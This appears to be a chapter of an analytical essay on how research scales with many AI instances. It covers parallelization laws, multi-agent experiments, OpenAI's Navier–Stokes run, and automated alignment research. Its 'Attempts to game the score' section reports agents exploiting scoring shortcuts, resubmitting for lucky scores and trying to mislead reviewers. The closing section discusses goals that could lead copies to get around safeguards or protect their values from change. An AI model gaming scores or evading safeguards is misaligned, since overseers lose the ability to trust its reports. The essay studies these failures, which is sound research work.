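Under Amdahl's law, if the serial share s is 5 percent, ten workers finish about 7 times faster than one, and a hundred finish about 17 times faster. A million finish just under 20 times faster, because the serial work still takes a twentieth of the original time. For a million instances to be half a million times faster than one, the serial share would have to be about one part in a million.

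The law applies to a task of fixed size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If the serial part takes 5 percent of the time and the rest of the job grows with the number of workers, a million workers do about 950,000 times as much as one could in the same period. A drug company with a million instances could therefore study far more compounds, but it couldn't get any single compound through its trials much sooner.

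Most research falls between these two cases, since each finding opens up several new lines of work. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated research as a network of about 723 steps in 17 layers, where a step can start only after the steps it builds on, and deeper steps take longer. Chai matched the network's shape to records of two real searches for better ways to train a language model and an image generator. A single agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to complete every step, while the longest chain of dependent steps takes about 93, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times sooner. In the real searches, the best results lay more than 90 percent of the way down, so extra agents could finish the upper layers quickly but would still have to wait for a long chain of steps before reaching a record result.

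Coordination also takes time, which neither Amdahl's formula nor Gustafson's includes. A group of n instances contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten instances have 45 possible conversations and a thousand have nearly half a million. With enough of this overhead, adding workers makes a team slower, as the software engineer Fred Brooks warned in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, Khailo (2026) reports that he produces about 70,000 lines of code a month with roughly four agents, and estimates that he would produce only 67,000 with eight. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members.

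Lines of code and token counts are poor measures of useful work. A large team can avoid most pairwise conversations by having instances post their results to a shared log, so that the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of instances instead of its square. Each instance then has to find the few messages that matter to it.

### The research production function

Growth economists use a formula that covers a whole field instead of one task. In the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the rate of progress is proportional to

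L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, measures how well simultaneous efforts add up. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ covers a different effect, which is that past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder.

At λ = 0.5, a million copies count as 1,000, the square root of a million. At λ = 0.2, they count as about 16. Doubling the population speeds up progress by 41 percent at λ = 0.5 and by 15 percent at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the millionth copy adds about one two-thousandth as much as the first, and at λ = 0.2 it adds about three millionths as much.

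On these figures, λ matters more than the exact number of copies. If the working figure of a million research instances is ten times too low, the effective number rises about threefold at λ = 0.5 and by 60 percent at λ = 0.2. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases it more than sixtyfold. Economists estimate λ from human research, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the same value would hold through a sudden jump to a million.

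Under the formula, making copies faster also adds more than running more of them. A cluster that can run a million copies at 10 tokens a second could, by simple arithmetic, run 100,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. At λ = 0.5, the smaller population counts as 316 researchers who each work ten times as fast, or about 3,160 at the original speed. The larger population counts as only 1,000. The advantage is greatest in mathematics and programming, because faster thinking doesn't speed up cell growth or training runs.

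### Copies that repeat each other's mistakes

A developer can also use many instances to judge the same question and average their answers. Suppose N instances each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of M independent estimates would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

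M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With r = 0.1, ten copies count as about 5 independent judges, a hundred count as about 9, and a million count as just under 10. The limit is 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of copies counts as more than 2 independent judges.

This formula applies when instances forecast the same event, grade the same essay or vote on whether the same experiment is worth running. It doesn't apply when they divide up the work. If a million instances each test a different compound, they carry out a million tests, although a shared misunderstanding of the procedure could spoil all of them.

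Correlation also matters much less when a reliable check can pick out the best answer. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best answer's expected lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between answers. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the lead by only about 5 percent. Shared errors can therefore ruin a vote among a million copies but barely affect the same copies' search for a proof that a computer can verify. The search will still miss any proof that no copy would think of.

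Real copies often behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same time gave their separate branches of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. These examples don't measure r. The agents also began with nearly identical contexts, and Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories.

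In open-ended research, copies making similar choices about what to work on may be a bigger problem than copies making similar errors of judgment. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argued in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that intellectually diverse groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. One of their examples is the cause of peptic ulcers. Most researchers blamed stomach acid for decades, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, which turned out to be correct. If a million copies all found the acid hypothesis more promising, there might be nobody working on the bacterial one.

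Instances also have to share what they know. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among four agents so that the facts known to all of them favored the wrong choice, while the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly between 17 and 36 percent of the time after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5, a much more capable model, scored about 85 percent. A single instance with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the facts reduced accuracy even for the best groups.

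### A ceiling that depends on tools

Under the research production function, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. At λ = 0.2, making a field a thousand times faster would take 10^15 researchers for every one it has now. Epoch AI's head of economics rejected the assumption that progress has no upper speed limit in July 2026. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asked readers to imagine a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

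Trammell's model therefore includes *parallelization technology*, which is whatever allows researchers to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Examples include a simulator that lets the factory test many layouts at once and software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a company's tools can absorb the work of 10,000 instances, another 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Improving the tools is also research and has its own ceiling.

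This ceiling affects the prospects for an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve AI, the improved AI makes better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating. In conventional models, the explosion happens if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Trammell found that with this ceiling, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The conventional result holds if parallelization technology keeps pace with the growth in research effort. If parallelization technology falls behind but still improves faster than the technological frontier, the explosion happens more slowly. If it can support no more than ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate endlessly.

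AI research has a ceiling partly because a training run is a long series of calculations, each depending on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or better methods. Researchers must also come up with different plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell thought AI copies might be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one. He expected a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, after which the usual constraints would apply again.

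The main weakness of Trammell's model is the lack of data. He gave no estimate of how quickly parallelization technology improves, and thought that a shortage of researchers had been the greater constraint for most of history. His ceiling applies only to the number of researchers, so progress could still accelerate if each instance became more intelligent or better at choosing experiments. Trammell considered the lack of variety among today's copies a severe limitation. He suggested that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. But he expected that developers could eventually make copies more varied than human researchers.

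### Dividing a fixed budget

Experiments with small teams show how much the task matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In another, they debated as equals. The other designs included an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks and checks the results, with or without direct contact between the workers. Every design had the same overall token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

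| Task | Single agent's average success | Relative change with a team, from worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

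Averaged across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. In financial analysis, where teams did best, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of budget before going into much depth.

The Minecraft tasks could not be divided this way. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens that it needed for planning.

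Teams were also less useful when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, coordination tended to do more harm than good. This was their most robust statistical result. Since models improve quickly, it suggests that a given task may benefit from a team for only a year or two. Developers will presumably then give their teams harder tasks, on which a single agent's success rate is below the threshold again.

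The number of reasoning turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. Extending that trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with 7 for one agent. The researchers also estimated from transcripts that mistakes multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately and about fourfold when an orchestrator checked their work. But by their count, teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

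Using different models didn't help much either. On the web tasks, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. This is evidence against a simple version of Singer and Garzino Demo's argument, although finding a fact on the web leaves much less room for unconventional ideas than choosing a research programme does.

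These results have limited relevance to a population of a million. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, on tasks that used far fewer tokens than the 100,000 to 1 million that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human work. Coordination takes up a larger share of a short job than of a long one. More importantly, Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and divided it among more agents, whereas a developer with a cluster of instances usually wants to know what happens when it adds computing power along with agents.

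Additional instances can add much more than this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites an Anthropic test in which a research tool made up of several Claude agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Performance rose with roughly the square root of the tokens used, so returns diminished but the extra tokens still helped. A single agent would have struggled to use them as effectively, because models become less reliable as their contexts get longer. Epoch AI believed that most economically important tasks could be divided this way, but called the actual fraction an open problem.

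### Agents that choose their own work

In these experiments, people largely decided how the agents would divide up a task, but agents can also do this themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the same code.

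With the model Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the forum group's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum group's advantage may therefore have come largely from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find.

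The forum changed how the agents worked. They built tools for themselves and specialized in different kinds of flaw, and the group kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, the much larger forum effort found 12 and missed nine. Because the forum group always had 45 members, the experiment can't show what a 46th would have added.

Finding flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents, since one agent's oversight doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, whose parts have to fit together. As the teams grew, the share of changes that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged into the game fell sharply. With 80 agents, each of these two models proposed around 900 changes and abandoned most of them, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged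 most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still merged their changes at a high rate. All the games were bad, so the agents' better teamwork did not make up for their poor taste.

The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 matters in Trammell's model because agents' ability to cooperate is part of parallelization technology. A team of 80 was too large for Sonnet 4.6 but not for Sonnet 5, so the ceiling may rise with each new generation of AI models, without any special effort to build better tools.

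Markus Buehler's group at MIT studied larger populations in SwarmWorld, a simulated environment where agents build objects from various materials. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents and a deterministic simulator that evaluates what they make. The agents coordinate partly through stigmergy, responding to what others have left in their surroundings, as ants follow scent trails. The researchers compared these populations with unconnected agents.

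In *SwarmWorld*, interaction helped most when success depended on "building and maintaining a technological ecology" (quoted in Downes, 2026), and was less valuable when the only goal was to find a single record-setting object. Nobody assigned roles, but some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers, and others carried ideas between groups. The mature society consisted of fairly separate neighbourhoods connected by a few hubs. Kim and colleagues had left open whether large populations could specialize on their own, and in this simulation the agents did. However, a deterministic simulator checks results much more reliably than most real research can, so agents in a laboratory might find it harder to build on each other's work.

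These results suggest that extra instances help most with AI research jobs that have many separate parts, each easy to check. Examples include searching code for bugs, testing thousands of training settings on small models, and attempting the separate lemmas of a proof. Extra instances should also help maintain a large library of research tools, because a tool made by one can save time for all the others. They add much less to a long derivation, a tightly connected software design or a decision about which question is worth asking. Those jobs depend on one line of thought or on good taste, and copies of the same model have similar taste.

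### Do more agents add intelligence or only speed?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam made the broadest case against expecting much from huge populations. He argued that extra agents mainly help solve many problems sooner and do much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the benefit often shrinks very quickly or stops altogether. He found it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without breakthroughs in how agents divide their work.

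Naam compared the gains in experiments with the curves that models of an intelligence explosion assume, using each curve's gain from one to ten agents as its unit. The gap was already large at 100 agents, and at a billion it reached several orders of magnitude. For illustration, if each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, a billion agents provide nine units of improvement, compared with about 14,600 if improvement grows with the square root of the number of agents (λ = 0.5).

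Naam also cited figures from his previous essay on OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If we treated tokens as a measure of researchers and experiments as a measure of progress, λ would be about 0.1, and a million copies would count as about four. But both assumptions are doubtful. Experiments need chips, which additional AI thinking can't produce, and extra tokens may go toward choosing better experiments instead of running more.

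The extrapolation to a billion agents is much weaker than the evidence at 100. Naam acknowledged that he had less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could change. In experiments that measure success on a benchmark, part of the flattening is unavoidable because no score can exceed 100 percent, a limit that does not apply to a field of research.

Noah Smith, an economics writer who republished Naam's essay, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models were improving steadily. If each copy keeps getting smarter, developers don't need more copies to get more intelligence. OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes equations looks like a more direct counterexample, but the number of agents in a successful run doesn't show how many were necessary.

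The line between speed and intelligence is also less clear in research than in a test. A problem may be out of reach because it needs a tool that nobody has built, and a population that builds the tool in a month instead of ten years makes the problem solvable much sooner. Naam's argument is stronger for problems that need a new concept. More copies give a model more chances to produce a concept it almost never produces, but a million copies with the same blind spot may all miss it.

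A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Trammell suggested giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The period must be fixed because progress on any problem eventually slows as the easy improvements run out, and this slowdown could be mistaken for a diminishing return to extra agents. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on the useful number of agents changes.

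## What have large teams of AI agents achieved in research?

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents answered a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. A month later, the company that ran them published results on hundreds of other open problems, and most of those results came from one agent each. Together, these successes make it hard to tell how much team size matters.

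### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must remain smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time, an event they call a singularity or "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

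OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that blowup can happen. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The central region shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set the unfinished model to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, whose members could message each other. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the fluid stays smooth, and C and D for a proof that it can break down.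 Separate groups worked on each side, so OpenAI did not have to guess in advance which was true.

The easier questions included blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents working together for about 50 hours showed that such a fluid can blow up even when no outside force acts on it. This surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to that version.

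People also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had this guidance.

The agents finished the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model less capable than the new one, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens for all the problems.

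Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen their work but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

OpenAI said the solution cost millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

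### How the 10,000 agents worked

If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, each wrote an average of about 41 tokens a second (130 billion tokens ÷ 3.2 billion agent-seconds, which is 10,000 × 88 × 3,600). That is five times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. The true rate was probably higher, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem partway through. If all 10,000 ran only for the last 38 hours, for example, each wrote about 95 tokens a second.

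On average, an agent in a group of that size wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. At the slower rate, that is one message about every 20 minutes. By Epoch AI's estimate, a person needs more than an hour and a half to do 48,000 tokens' worth of thinking. The agents therefore worked mostly alone and reported to each other occasionally.

The messages also can't have connected every agent to every other agent. A group of 10,000 contains nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at least 94 percent of the pairs exchanged none. If every message went to the whole group, each agent would have received more than eight messages a second for 88 hours. Either most agents knew little about what most of the others were doing, or something filtered and summarized the messages for them. People did some of this filtering and summarizing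 when they consolidated insights between groups.

The Euler result took a hundred agents 50 hours. That is 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months of work for a single agent. Navier–Stokes took 176 times as much work: 880,000 agent-hours, or a century for one agent.

### What the size of the team contributed

OpenAI did not report giving the Navier–Stokes problem to a smaller team with the same model, so nobody outside the company can say whether 100 or 1,000 agents would have succeeded. The model also improved during the run, the agents received the Euler solution, and people decided which insights to circulate. OpenAI moved agents toward the problem that looked easiest to solve, so the largest group would have had a good chance of success even if its size made no difference.

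The agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on the other problems, more than on Navier–Stokes. That work included the Euler result, but OpenAI announced no solution to another Millennium problem. This is weak evidence that large numbers of agents are not enough by themselves, because the company cut those efforts short.

The agents also started from a human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be too irregular to satisfy the prize rules. The remaining task was to find a sequence whose combined force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description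 of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

This matters for Naam's argument that extra agents mostly add speed. The agents had to overcome a well-defined obstacle that had stopped the people who knew the method best, but they did not have to invent a new way of thinking about fluids. A large group suits such work because it can try many constructions at once and drop the ones that fail.

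The clearest benefit of using many agents was that it saved time. At 41 tokens a second, one agent would need 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. Most of that text presumably went into approaches that failed. If only one token in a thousand contributed to the proof, a single agent that avoided every failed approach could have written the useful part in about five weeks. A real agent would also have to work through failed approaches, one after another.

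### Hundreds of results from single agents

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, again from an unreleased model. OpenAI said that most of them came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. It very roughly converts this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, and concludes that this rules out teams of 10,000 agents.

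OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level.

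The Navier–Stokes proof used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 percent of the attempts succeeded. If the failures used as many tokens as the successes, all 4,000 attempts used between 4 billion and 80 billion tokens, less than the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

Four thousand attempts is also a large amount of parallel work, but agents working on separate problems don't have to coordinate, and they can fail 91 percent of the time without much loss. A developer that wants as many discoveries as possible may do better with thousands of separate researchers than with one huge team, but one that wants a particular discovery doesn't have that choice. The October results are problems that a single agent was able to solve, and they don't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

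Earlier results also came from small efforts. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open mathematics problems would cost roughly $2,000, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In July 2026, OpenAI released a prompt that had led to a proof of a 50-year-old conjecture. The prompt told the model to delegate its work to as many as 64 agents, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought most of the prompt served to make the model put in enough effort. The extra agents may therefore have helped by keeping the model working as well as by dividing up the task.

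The best-known result from a person working with AI is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, the mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster, announced it in November 2026 and credited Claude as his partner. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about the discovery and gives a six-week timeline, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on November 16.

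Alpöge wrote that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument chains together many operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X of them for a sum of length X over the prime numbers and their powers. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians. In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller advance that Claude made after being asked to resolve the hypothesis itself.

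Alpöge was a single mathematician working with Claude, but the proof could have come from a few long conversations or from thousands of agents. He had access to the computing power of a large AI company, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he has not disclosed how much of it he used.

| Result (2026) | Agents | Time | Tokens written |
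|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup, September | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not published |
| Navier–Stokes blowup, September | about 10,000 in the successful group | about 88 hours | about 130 billion |
| 372 problems, October | mostly one per problem | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each | roughly 1 million to 20 million each |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | not disclosed | about six weeks | not disclosed |

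### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's two experiments in automating alignment research used much smaller teams but measured the agents' work more carefully. Both gave the agents a numerical score to improve.

The first, which Anthropic published in April 2026, concerned *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

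(strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak teacher).

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for another five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

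Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. A remote server scored their ideas. Anthropic also gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and scored less than three times the human result, instead of more than four times. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made their results much worse, because the copies did better when they could try small experiments before larger ones.

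The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one of ten faults in a small language model, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Four other agents first surveyed the published research. The five then repeatedly proposed a training method, submitted its code to a monitor, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result to a shared forum and leaderboard.

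These agents are a practical example of bounded instances. Every attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file that listed the agent's earlier attempts and their scores. Each session was short, but the work continued for up to 48 hours, and for nine of the ten faults the team tried between 151 and 221 methods. The best score kept rising from session to session. The time limit on each session did little to hold back the team because a training method and its score are easy to write down and pass on.

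Each test score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven improvement. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests but only 5 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of about 32 percent. By this measure, the best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

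For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their scores. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so dozens of times. The researchers suggested that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

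#### Sharing and variety

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues tested shared memory directly by removing the forum for the sycophancy task, so that the agents could no longer read each other's results. The score fell by about a quarter, from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Removing the literature survey seemed to matter more, with the score falling from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. However, each condition ran only once, and the starting scores of the two comparisons differ by about six points, which is as large as the forum's apparent effect.

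Different starting points helped a lot in the April experiment. In the August experiment, however, teams that explored a wider range of ideas did no better than others, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The August agents mostly followed the dominant published approach, with 98 percent of their sycophancy methods using the same basic technique. This probably worked because other researchers had already found good techniques for these faults. If the published approach were wrong, as it once was for stomach ulcers, following it would waste most of the team's effort.

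Chen and colleagues also tried to force originality by accepting only methods that another model rated as sufficiently new. The winning methods scored at least as well as before. In a separate test where an AI auditor talked with the trained models, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

#### Do the methods work elsewhere?

A high score may only show that the agents learned the quirks of one test. When Anthropic applied the best method from April to new subjects, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't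 show that such methods always fail at scale.

The August methods generalized better. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected kept that gain on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This may be partly because the agents had to improve results on several different tests at once, since optimizing for only one did not produce general improvements.

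In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But the trial covered only the ten chosen faults, and Chen and colleagues warned that the result does not apply to alignment as a whole.

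#### Attempts to game the score

Some agents in both experiments looked for shortcuts. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task about judging whether code was correct, another realized that it could run the code and read off the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified both entries.

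In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues cautioned that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

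Luck can inflate a large team's best score even when no agent cheats. If 150 methods each receive a slightly random score, the highest is probably too high, and the excess tends to grow with the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this bias in their comparison with human researchers. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the main difficulty in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them. A million instances would make evaluation much harder unless evaluation methods improved as the number of ideas grew.

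## Do copies of one model pursue one goal?

Copies of one language model have identical weights, so they are likely to act alike in the same situation, but they can still work against each other. Two copies of a chess program do this when they play each other, because each chooses moves that help its own side win. Whether copies of a language model pursue one goal depends on what their goals refer to and where those goals come from.

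### Where an instance's goals come from

A goal can contain a word like "my", which refers to something different for each instance. An instance might aim to finish its own task, or to raise its own score during training. If a million copies each have the goal "raise my score", they have a million different goals, and they compete whenever they need the same chips, files or credit. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly flooded the system with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

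Goals also differ in how widely they apply. A *context-set goal* comes from the instructions and documents in an instance's context, so a new prompt replaces it. A *cross-context goal* comes from training and affects what the model does on many unrelated tasks.

| | Concerns the instance's own result | Concerns a shared outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Context-set** | Finish my part of the code | Prove the conjecture we are all working on |
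| **Cross-context** | Get a high score on whatever I am doing | Protect people from harm, or protect this model's values from change |

A developer who tells every instance to prove the same conjecture gives them a common goal and can remove it by changing the instructions. A cross-context goal about a shared outcome is much harder to remove. It could also lead instances on unrelated tasks to work together without being asked, which is roughly what Karnofsky's scenario assumes. A cross-context desire for a high personal score wouldn't unite instances in the same way, but it would give them all a reason to get around the same safeguards and perhaps to trade methods for doing so.

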